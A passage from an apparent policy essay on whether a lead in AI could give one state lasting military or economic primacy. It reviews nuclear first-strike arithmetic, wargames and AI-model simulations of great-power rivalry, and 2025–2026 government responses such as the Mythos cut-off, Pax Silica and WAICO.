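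Even a well-equipped leader would face an opponent that adapts. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the military gains from being first are smaller than they appear. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Each side also makes the enemy's most effective weapon its main target, so the leader would need constant replacements. Its manufacturing capacity would therefore limit the advantage it could get from AI.

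Weisiger also doubts that superior intelligence can remove risk from war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on the Allies misreading the main attack. If they had understood it sooner, they could have cut off the German army in the Ardennes. A very capable AI system might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble. An opponent that varies its behaviour will sometimes beat a perfect strategist, and a new military AI system may have weaknesses that an opponent can learn to exploit.

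This argument is strong for battles between large armies that both use modern technology, but weaker for cyberattacks. Weisiger observes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, but human hackers did most of the work in those attacks. AI systems that attack thousands of networks at once could do more damage, although they could not easily reach a computer with no outside connection. They will also become cheap. AISI spent about $85 on each simulated attack with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a weaker country using the cheaper model could make about seventy times as many attempts for the same money. More attempts would not help with a step the model could not do.

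### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might avoid most of these delays if AI also transformed industry. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone.

The argument depends on how growth works once machines can do nearly all labour. Today a large economy does not grow faster than a small one just because it is larger. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year and one starts twice as large, it stays twice as large. If robots build robots and AI systems do the research, growth could speed up as the economy expands, because a larger output pays for more researchers as well as more factories.

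Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts at 40 and takes two years to double, while its rival starts at 20 and takes four. After three years the leader is at 160 and the rival is at 32. The leader is five times as large instead of twice as large, and the ratio keeps rising. If this continued, the leader could end up with most of the world's output, and its rivals could not match it even by combining.

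The example assumes that each country relies only on its own ideas and savings. But a rival could buy the leader's machines, copy its methods or attract its investors, and several rivals that shared research and markets could grow like one larger economy. Factories also need power stations, minerals and land, which can't be expanded as fast as software. If these limits held both countries to the same growth rate, the ratio between their economies would stop rising.

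Forethought's case weakens one of the main objections to primacy, that a better model cannot make steel or drones. But such a boom would take years and be visible from space, so rivals would have time to respond while they still had most of the world's industry. They would also still have nuclear weapons, so the leader would have to spend part of its new wealth on defences good enough to stop nearly every missile.

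### What a disarming strike would require

To destroy or block almost all of a nuclear power's second-strike force, an attacker would need several things to be true on the same day:

- The attacker knows where every missile submarine is, including those on patrol.
- It can tell mobile launchers from decoys, even after they leave their bases.
- It can destroy missiles in silos before the defender's leaders decide to launch them.
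- It can cut the links between leaders and missile crews, and the crews have no orders that allow them to fire without contact.
- It can shoot down nearly everything that survives.
- No other nuclear state retaliates on the defender's behalf.

The attacker could never rehearse all of this together against a real opponent. Some defenders have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed, so cutting the link to London would not reliably prevent retaliation.

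A success rate of 95 percent would be a remarkable military achievement and would still fail. By common estimates, China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of a force that size, 30 warheads would survive:

| Share destroyed | Warheads that survive | Warheads that arrive if defences stop half | Warheads that arrive if defences stop 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
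| 90 percent | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 95 percent | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 99 percent | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The figures below 1 are averages, so they don't rule out losing a city. With six surviving warheads and defences that stop 90 percent, the attacker has a 47 percent chance of losing at least one. Present defences are much worse. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired all of them at 30 incoming warheads, about 10 would get through, even if the enemy used no decoys.

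The table also treats every warhead as a separate target, but real warheads are grouped together, and one missed submarine can carry a dozen missiles. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance against each one. With a 95 percent chance against each, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1 percent.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to overcome the difficulties of a disarming strike. AI can improve the search for submarines and launchers, but an attacker would have to defeat every part of the other side's nuclear force at nearly the same moment. Weisiger similarly argues that rational leaders will not attempt such a strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and missiles are easier to launch than to stop.

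RAND researcher Edward Geist adds that AI can also help the side that is hiding. It can design decoys and produce false signals to fool the enemy's sensors and the software that interprets them. The defender only needs to leave the attacker unsure about a few launchers to make an attack too dangerous.

Pimpale makes one of the more detailed cases on the other side. In a scenario set in the 2030s, AI makes research, satellites and interceptors much cheaper. The leader strikes in peacetime, when most of the rival's mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few of its submarines are at sea. It then relies on thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space to stop the weapons it missed. This has a partial precedent. In the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and a secret 1983 study found that, under generous assumptions, it might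 be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Pimpale expects some weapons to survive a first strike and considers missile defence essential to the plan. They mostly disagree about whether a country could build an enormous defensive system before its opponent found a way around it. Between 2019 and 2025, SpaceX put roughly 9,000 working communications satellites into orbit, more than anyone else. Pimpale's system needs about eleven times as many, and each would have to hit a missile.

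The defender's countermeasures are often cheaper and quicker than the attacker's improvements. It can send more submarines to sea, dig tunnels, build decoys or prepare to launch as soon as its radars detect an attack. If it doubles its force to 1,200 warheads, 60 would survive a strike that destroys 95 percent. Pimpale replies that a country with better AI could respond faster to each countermeasure, but accepts that the ability to retaliate is usually easier to keep than the ability to defend. Some of the defender's options, especially launching on warning, would also make an accidental war more likely.

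Time is the weakest part of the case for a disarming strike. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare one after gaining a sufficient AI lead. A rival nine months behind, the longest gap forecast at the end of 2026, would reach the same level of AI at least fifteen months before the leader was ready. The plan could work only if the gap became several times longer than it is now, or if the lead compounded so quickly that the rival could not use what it learned. The leader could try to hide its preparations, for instance by presenting interceptors as data centres in space, but a single spy could expose them and provoke the attack the leader wanted to prevent.

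Some governments may accept more risk than these calculations allow. Pimpale points out that an authoritarian state, or one already at war, might tolerate the loss of a city or two. A strike that leaves an expected two warheads intact could then look acceptable in a crisis, particularly if the leader believed the other side was about to attack. An imperfect ability to disarm an opponent can therefore be dangerous even though it gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage.

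### Keeping a rival disarmed

A successful strike would still leave the other country's scientists, factories and knowledge of how to build a bomb. The leader would have to prevent that country from rearming for as long as the advantage was supposed to last. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors spent more than seven years dismantling Iraq's weapons programmes, and the Iraqi government repeatedly obstructed them. Iraq had just lost a war and had about 20 million people, compared with China's 1.4 billion.

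Weisiger notes that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. He expects AI to make this harder in one respect, because people who suspect a foreign power of manipulating them with AI propaganda may resist that power more stubbornly. But AI could also make supervision much cheaper by searching satellite images and intercepted messages for signs of a new weapons programme, work that would otherwise occupy thousands of analysts. The leading state would still need people to enter suspicious sites, and soldiers to protect them if the local population refused to let them in.

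## Wargames, laboratory experiments and simulations

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival close to a decisive lead in AI. Researchers have put people in that position in wargames, tested parts of the problem in experiments with volunteers playing for small prizes, and run simulations in which AI models play the governments.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented wargame on the subject is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise usually for 8 to 12 people. Players race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team can take any two policy actions it can think of, and it divides its researchers and computing power among AI projects.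 Teams may keep their choices secret, and they all commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In "quite a few games", the side behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacker was usually a government and its home company acting as one bloc, and it attacked after learning from published research or espionage that the leader was close. In a typical case, China and Tencent launched a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project or steal the results. Some teams instead used armed force, including nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan,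 mainly for its chip factories. The invasion slowed the American companies but did not stop them.

Trailing players rarely accepted the leader's terms. The two governments often negotiated near the end, but they were short of time and usually failed to reach a deal. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong AI programme chose to cheat. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome depended on a guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy, but they could not solve the commitment problem of making the winner honour it.

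Few leads lasted to the end of a game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. One bloc commonly led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a late theft could erase the AI lead. Occasionally a team won through cyber power before any team had reached the most advanced AI.

These frequencies come from the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and decided what happened in it. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games, so "quite a few" could mean eight or twenty. Most of the players were Europeans and North Americans with an interest in AI, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Players are also more willing to launch desperate attacks when a game is about to end, because they won't have to live with the consequences.

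The games provide even less evidence about counter-coalitions, because they had no teams for other countries. In early versions, the designers tried adding players without advanced AI research or direct authority over it, and found that these players could do little and seldom changed the outcome. Most middle powers may really have this little influence, but the result may also reflect what the game tracked. A Dutch team, for example, would need rules that let it withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. In the alliances that did form, each government joined with companies from its own country.

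A moderator's assumptions can also shape how a game unfolds. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This was the moderator's judgement, but the players had to treat it as fact.

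### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Participants discuss a crisis for two hours and recommend what the government should do. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at roughly 13 people per session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

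*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the American president. They first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. A leading American company then says that it has reached what it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

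Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, including steps that would require bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not say how many took each view, and six runs would be a small sample even if they did. If one group in three would choose an action, there is about a 9 percent chance that none of six groups would choose it.

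Everyone in Two Moonshots played the American side, and the script fixed what China did. The exercise therefore shows how a leader might react to a challenger, but gives almost no evidence of how the challenger would react to the leader. It does suggest that the time a government needs to notice a danger includes time to argue about whether the danger is real. The participants had to judge China's 12-month schedule and the company's claim before they could agree on a response.

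RAND Europe and its partners recruited more senior players for three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. According to Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers during an AI-enabled crisis. The exercises dealt with AI safety and cyber misuse, so they did not test how a coalition would form against a state seeking dominance.

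### Experiments on bargaining and alliances

Laboratory experiments give up realism for control. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley tested the commitment problem by having volunteers bargain over money while their bargaining strength changed between rounds. Tingley varied the chance of further rounds and found that a higher chance led to more costly conflict, as the theory predicts, although in many other experiments people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

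An example, with figures that are not Tingley's, shows why. Suppose $10 is at stake in each round and fighting costs $2. The weaker player has a 40 percent chance of winning everything by fighting in this round, but no chance in later rounds. If the game will last two rounds on average, fighting is worth 0.4 × $20 − $2 = $6, and the other player can prevent a fight by conceding this round's $10. If the game will last ten rounds on average, fighting is worth $38, which is more than the other player can concede in this round.

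Tingley's result shows that people respond to a shift in power roughly as the models predict, at least when they know from the rules that it is coming. A government facing a rival's AI programme would have to estimate the shift from incomplete intelligence. It could also look for allies or speed up its own programme, neither of which was possible in the experiment. A mistake would have far worse consequences than the loss of a few dollars.

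The best-known experiments on whether the weak unite against the strong are from the 1950s. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had 30 groups of three male students race around a board. Each player multiplied the roll of a die by a fixed weight, and any two could join forces if they agreed how to divide the prize. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied against the strongest in about two-thirds of the games, although any pair was certain to win. When one player was stronger than the other two together, the players formed no alliance in most games, as the sociologist Theodore Caplow had expected.

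Harold Kelley and John Arrowood suspected that the students had misunderstood the game because the weights kept changing. In 1960 they gave players a simpler version and more practice, and the preference for an alliance of the weak became much less pronounced. Governments could make the same mistake, particularly early on, while nobody knows how much military power a better AI model provides. A lead that looks impressive but has no military value could then provoke a coalition that breaks up as its members learn more.

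*Brothers in arms* (2013), by the economists Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath, tested how allies behave in a contest against a common opponent. In some versions, the winning allies then had to fight each other over the prize. Players left much less of the work to their partners than theory predicts, and the prospect of a later fight did not discourage them from contributing. Their solidarity could vanish quickly once the opponent was gone. This is mildly encouraging for a coalition against an AI leader, since fear of one's partners may be less of an obstacle than theory predicts. But the experimenters assigned players to alliances, so the experiment did not test whether they would choose to join one.

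### AI models as governments

AI models can play thousands of games for little money. Adl and Williams used eight models from American, Chinese and European companies to simulate the dispute over Greenland. In each game, models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. They chose simultaneously from eight actions, including making an offer, appealing to an international institution, applying economic pressure and conceding.

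The simulation builds on their model of a tipping point in NATO. Leaving out a term for loyalty to the victim, an ally joins the resistance to the United States when

*b* − *K*/(*n* + 1) > *w* − *P* × *n*/*N*

Here *b* is what the ally gains by upholding the rule against coercion, *K* is the total cost of resistance, *n* is the number of others already resisting, *w* is the benefit of staying quiet, and *P* × *n*/*N* is the embarrassment of staying out while *n* of *N* allies resist. If *b* is 2, *K* is 12, *w* is 1, *P* is 3 and *N* is 30, an ally will join once seven others have. Without the embarrassment, it would wait for twelve.

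The simulation could not test this threshold directly, because a single model played the whole of NATO. Adl and Williams instead compared games in which Russia was told to act as a spoiler with games in which it was not. They expected a spoiler to make the other players more aggressive, but in the English-language games the share of escalatory moves was 16.1 percent with a spoiler and 22.2 percent without one. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have encouraged restraint in the others. That would fit NATO's history of cohesion against an outside threat, but the change in Russia's instructions could have affected the results for other reasons.

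The prompt's description of the situation had the clearest effect. Escalatory moves made up 10.7 percent of all moves with the basic prompt and 28.6 percent when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. The rate rose for all eight models, most for Kimi K2.6 and least for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the measure counts an American threat and a Danish countermeasure in the same way, so the increase could reflect coercion, resistance or both. With a prompt about international law and self-determination, the rate was 10.9 percent. Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercive language, but they used the two prompts in separate games. Their games with a mixed prompt would be a better test.

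The data also have a serious flaw, because many of the game files hold placeholder output from a testing program instead of answers from AI models. By the study's own classification, this is true of 1,160 of the 3,615 files (which cover 3,604 distinct games), and another 270 are uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real. This undermines one of the study's main findings, that the United States obtained concessions without coercion in 58 games, since 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese. Even the English games behind the main results include 317 with placeholder output. The simulator also recorded a cooperative offer when a call to a model failed, which makes the models look somewhat more peaceful than they were.

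Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) test models on alliances more directly in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 of them about alliances. The researchers then swapped different countries into the roles to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Each alliance question offers a choice between balancing and one alternative, which is bandwagoning, buck-passing or seeking as much power as possible.

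The models' advice differed in all four subject areas, most on escalation and intervention and less on alliances. The models often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, so the advice could depend on a country's name as well as its position in the scenario. The benchmark counts both arming and joining an alliance as balancing, so it cannot show whether a model would predict a coalition or a rival that arms alone. No other player reacts to the model's answer. The seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

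Both studies are good evidence about how particular models respond to particular prompts, but weak evidence about governments. A model asked to play Denmark draws on what people have written about Denmark and about international politics, including the theories under test. If it balances against a stronger state, it may only be repeating those theories. It also has no voters, army or territory to lose. Running one model a thousand times does not produce a sample of a thousand independent governments, so the tiny margins of error in such studies apply only to the model's behaviour.

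These tendencies could still matter if governments rely on models for advice. Jensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon was already exploring AI for decision support and planning, and the State Department was encouraging its staff to experiment with it. An official who describes a rival's project as an attempt at domination might receive more aggressive advice than one who describes the same project neutrally.

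### The coalition that nobody has tested

In these studies, people and models reacted strongly to what they expected to happen soon. Trailing teams in Intelligence Rising attacked when they thought the leader was close to finishing, and RAND's participants favoured aggressive measures if they believed a first-mover advantage would last. A leader's announcements could therefore shorten *R*, the time its rivals need to respond, even before its technology has changed the military balance. The failed negotiations in Intelligence Rising suggest that an agreement is hard to reach once a crisis has begun.

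But none of the studies lets several independent governments choose between joining an AI leader and joining a coalition against it:

| Study | Players | Number of runs | Third parties that could choose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12 people | 43 games | None |
| Two Moonshots | American advisers | 6 sessions | None |
| Vinacke and Arkoff's board game | 3 students | 90 games with weights of 4, 3 and 2 | Any of the three, but with no AI or armies |
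| Greenland simulation | 6 AI models per game | 3,604 games, many with placeholder output | Canada, Russia and NATO as a single player |
| Foreign policy benchmark | 1 AI model at a time | 66,473 questions | The state receiving advice, but nobody reacts |

Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply with a wargame that gives Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and the Gulf states their own teams, secret objectives and control over parts of the supply chain. They could vary the size of the leader's advantage and how it treats its partners, and record every outcome. This would help them distinguish fear of the leader's power from objections to its conduct.

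Even a much better game would compress years into an afternoon. Britain took 36 years after German unification to settle its disputes with both France and Russia, and in that time governments fell, monarchs died and a new generation of officials took over. Players cannot build up decades of distrust in a few hours, or lose interest in a threat that is slow to arrive. They also know that nobody will die if they miscalculate. That freedom led to nuclear war in a few games of Intelligence Rising, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

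## What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Few governments tried to check American primacy in AI during 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, Washington cut foreigners off from two of the strongest American models. Over the next seven weeks, eleven countries and the European Union joined an American-led technology partnership. China resisted American pressure more effectively, but it acted alone. American allies joined together fastest to resist Washington over Greenland rather than over AI.

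### The June cut-off

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos only with selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. The company then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Any relief among American allies lasted less than two weeks.

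On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a public version of the same model with added safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone. Its weaker models stayed available.

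Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked Fable's hacking abilities in only one instance, and that it would produce similar results with other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, the administration also made OpenAI hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon therefore cannot fully explain the restrictions on the company, though some observers thought the administration was punishing it again for that dispute. The administration later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

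The directive hurt the United States as well as its partners. Anthropic's foreign engineers could not use the company's best models, and the AI critic Gary Marcus expected such treatment to send many Chinese-born researchers back to China. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, found it absurd that a government that favoured selling advanced AI chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models.

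The episode is a limited test of how states respond to military dominance, because the allies lost a valuable tool but nobody threatened to use it against them. They had good reason to reduce their dependence on American suppliers, but much less reason to form an alliance against the United States.

### European alarm and European money

European politicians reacted within days, and Nolan (2026) collected many of their statements in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore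 and Britain. His proposal came closest to external balancing, but he spoke as one legislator, and no government had committed money to it.

Much of Europe's spending and lawmaking on AI had begun earlier. In February 2025, the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres). On 3 June 2026, nine days before the directive, the European Commission proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. One, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimated that the whole package would need €422 billion of investment over a decade but did not settle who would pay. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty.

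On 30 July, the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, the largest new European commitment after the cut-off. The EU and its member states offered up to €10 billion and hoped to attract at least €20 billion in private money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the public commitment had shrunk since February 2025. The full €30 billion, about $35 billion, is 5 percent of the $700 billion or more that five American companies may spend in 2026. The Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal in September.

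The EU is hedging by building some means to do without American suppliers while still relying on them. Mistral, the French company that European politicians most often present as their alternative, increasingly depends on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

NATO members mostly wanted more access to American AI. Just before the alliance met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European governments were demanding access to models such as Mythos while developing their own defence AI. The subject was barely on the summit's official agenda. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to test Mythos. An ally that asks for the leader's best model is bandwagoning, even if it complains about the terms, because it is seeking the leader's protection.

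### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined it in signing the initiative's declaration on 12 December. Two days later, Singapore's digital ministry described the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). Members can take part in shared investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate export controls and depend less on China. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, as saying that aligned policies could "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, roads and other infrastructure abroad.

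India joined in February, at a summit in New Delhi where many participants were discussing a possible coalition of middle powers. By mid-May, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway had also signed, and the Netherlands was taking part without signing. Canada was an observer.

The cut-off did not stop this growth. The European Union, Germany and Greece signed the non-binding declaration on 23 June, eleven days after the directive. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal followed on 26 June, and Italy signed on 31 July. European discussions about joining had started before the cut-off, so these signatures are not evidence that governments approved of the cut-off. But a government that wanted to retaliate against Washington for it could easily have delayed signing.

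Governments can sign the same document for different reasons. Japan sides with the United States partly to balance against China, the nearer threat. Paraguay has much less to fear from China, so its motive is more likely access to American investment. The United Arab Emirates is harder to classify. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the country's policy as alignment from a position of strength. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", which is close to a definition of hedging. He also argued that the United States needs other countries to use its technology to keep its global position.

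Members do not have equal standing. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* distinguishes allies, which help to build the technology, from clients, which buy chips and services under American conditions. In May, the head of a Philippine state development agency said that his government had rejected American conditions for a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone. He said that Washington wanted the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. Helberg denied seeking immunity, and the Philippines remained a member.

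### China's rival organisation

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but failed to secure formal approval for it that year. On 17 June 2026, five days after the American directive, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that China was speeding up WAICO's creation. The cut-off helped Chinese diplomats, but it may not explain the timing, because China was already due to host a large AI conference in Shanghai in July.

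Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement just before that conference, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the founders, which include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. At least seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

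WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, is based on a treaty, so it is legally more formal than Pax Silica. Its stated purposes are cooperation on innovation and wider access to AI, not defence. It is a form of soft balancing for China because it gives Beijing a forum for AI rules in which Washington has no seat. Many of the other members probably joined for cheaper technology.

The other members add little to China's ability to build better AI, since none makes leading models or the most advanced chips, but they can supply customers, minerals and diplomatic support. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* thought the organisation could give Chinese companies an early advantage in developing markets. That would strengthen China slowly, through sales and partnerships.

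Countries facing American restrictions cannot be sure of access to Chinese technology either. In August, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). But China also promotes open-weight models, and nobody can switch off a copy that a user already has.

### The letter telling partners to choose

The same report said that the State Department had drafted a letter telling American partners that they could not belong to both camps. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of an "AI Opportunity Statement" that the United States had issued in June. This group is larger than Pax Silica, and its commitments are even looser. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as a symbolic agreement on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision".

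In the letter, the American drafters called Pax Silica a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives", and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

The immediate cause was that Kazakhstan had signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants, and it would lose American investment if it sided with China. Siding with the United States would anger China and Russia, its two powerful neighbours.

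The letter had not gone out when Reuters described it on 14 August, and it is unclear whether the State Department ever sent it. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Azattyq Asia, a Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe, cited reports that Kazakhstan faced pressure to choose between the two, but Kazakhstan still belonged to both in November.

Singapore has resisted exclusive camps more openly. MDDI told parliament that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would weigh the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives. It added that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on either bloc. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), called Pax Silica good and overdue but questioned tying it to a choice between the United States and China. He said governments might not want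 to rely on American policies that could change after Trump.

Pax Silica attracts hedging governments mainly because joining requires so little of them, and an ultimatum would remove that attraction. Some members would probably side with the United States if forced to choose. Others might leave, which would make the American-led group smaller but more committed.

### Countries with something to withhold

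China's most effective response to American pressure used minerals rather than AI. On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, China announced broad licensing rules for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. By 10 November, the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

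This was soft balancing by one state, and it forced a partial American retreat within six weeks. China did not need to notice a distant threat or persuade an ally, and it had built its position in rare earths over decades. The six weeks therefore show only how fast China could use an existing advantage.

Several middle powers have comparable advantages. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Germany makes the optics inside them, Japan supplies chip materials, and South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory. So far, the Netherlands has used its position mainly to help the United States. It has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and it added restrictions in 2023. In June 2026, Dutch officials and companies were worried about how more American controls would affect ASML's sales.

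If a Dutch government wanted to pressure Washington, it would face two problems. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could stop production too. Most of these machines also go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips for customers around the world. A ban on new machines would slow the growth of chip production over several years but leave existing machines running. Refusing to service those would do damage sooner, but it would also harm countries the Dutch would want as partners.

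Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every future they examine. They classify those futures by how quickly the best AI systems improve and by the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top systems are than cheap or free ones.

In the "Chokepoint World" scenario, AI progress is fast and the gap between the leading developers and their rivals is large. A few American companies stop rivals from copying their models, American chip controls remain effective, and the gap with China widens quickly. The United States can then keep the best systems to itself and has reason to do so, so governments without access need to have something that the United States cannot do without. "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die" and "Tiered Access" cover the other combinations of fast or slow progress with a large or small gap. Each scenario requires a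 different strategy. For example, a country that spends everything on building its own model may find that it should have spent the money on using other countries' models well.

A country can be in more than one of these worlds at once. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to an older Anthropic model or a Chinese one and probably notice little difference. A government agency using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own networks had no good substitute, because other models were much further behind in hacking ability. Pressure to respond to a cut-off would therefore come mainly from security services, while most of the economy carried on as before.

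### The case for a joint effort

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea develop AI together, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". They would share what requires scale, such as large training runs, computing facilities and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. Members would keep buying from American companies and using Chinese open-weight models where these are cheap and safe, but no single supplier could halt their most important services.

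The proposal concentrates on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals, railways and defence maintenance. American companies are less entrenched in these sectors than in office software, and many governments would refuse a Chinese controller in a power station, however low its price. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and is too far ahead in ordinary automation to compete with on cost.

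Japan and South Korea are supporting national AI projects that could contribute to a counter-coalition, but no treaty or shared budget connects them. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project to build AI models for robots and industry, and a government agency has chosen it for support. South Korea pays several domestic groups to compete in building national models. According to its science ministry, Epoch AI's list of notable AI models for 2025 includes eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

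Noetra also shows how hard independence would be, since its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the United States could refuse to license. Brookings expects a serious joint effort to provoke threats of this kind, along with tighter rules on cloud services, new tariffs on chips and pressure through military alliances. It suggests stockpiling chips and designing systems that can move between suppliers. It advises against using ASML's machines or Korean memory as leverage, because this would start the confrontation that members want to avoid. Winter-Levy and colleagues place more emphasis on such leverage, which they treat as the best insurance in a Chokepoint World. The two positions may be close in practice, because the United States has a reason for restraint only if it believes its partners could retaliate.

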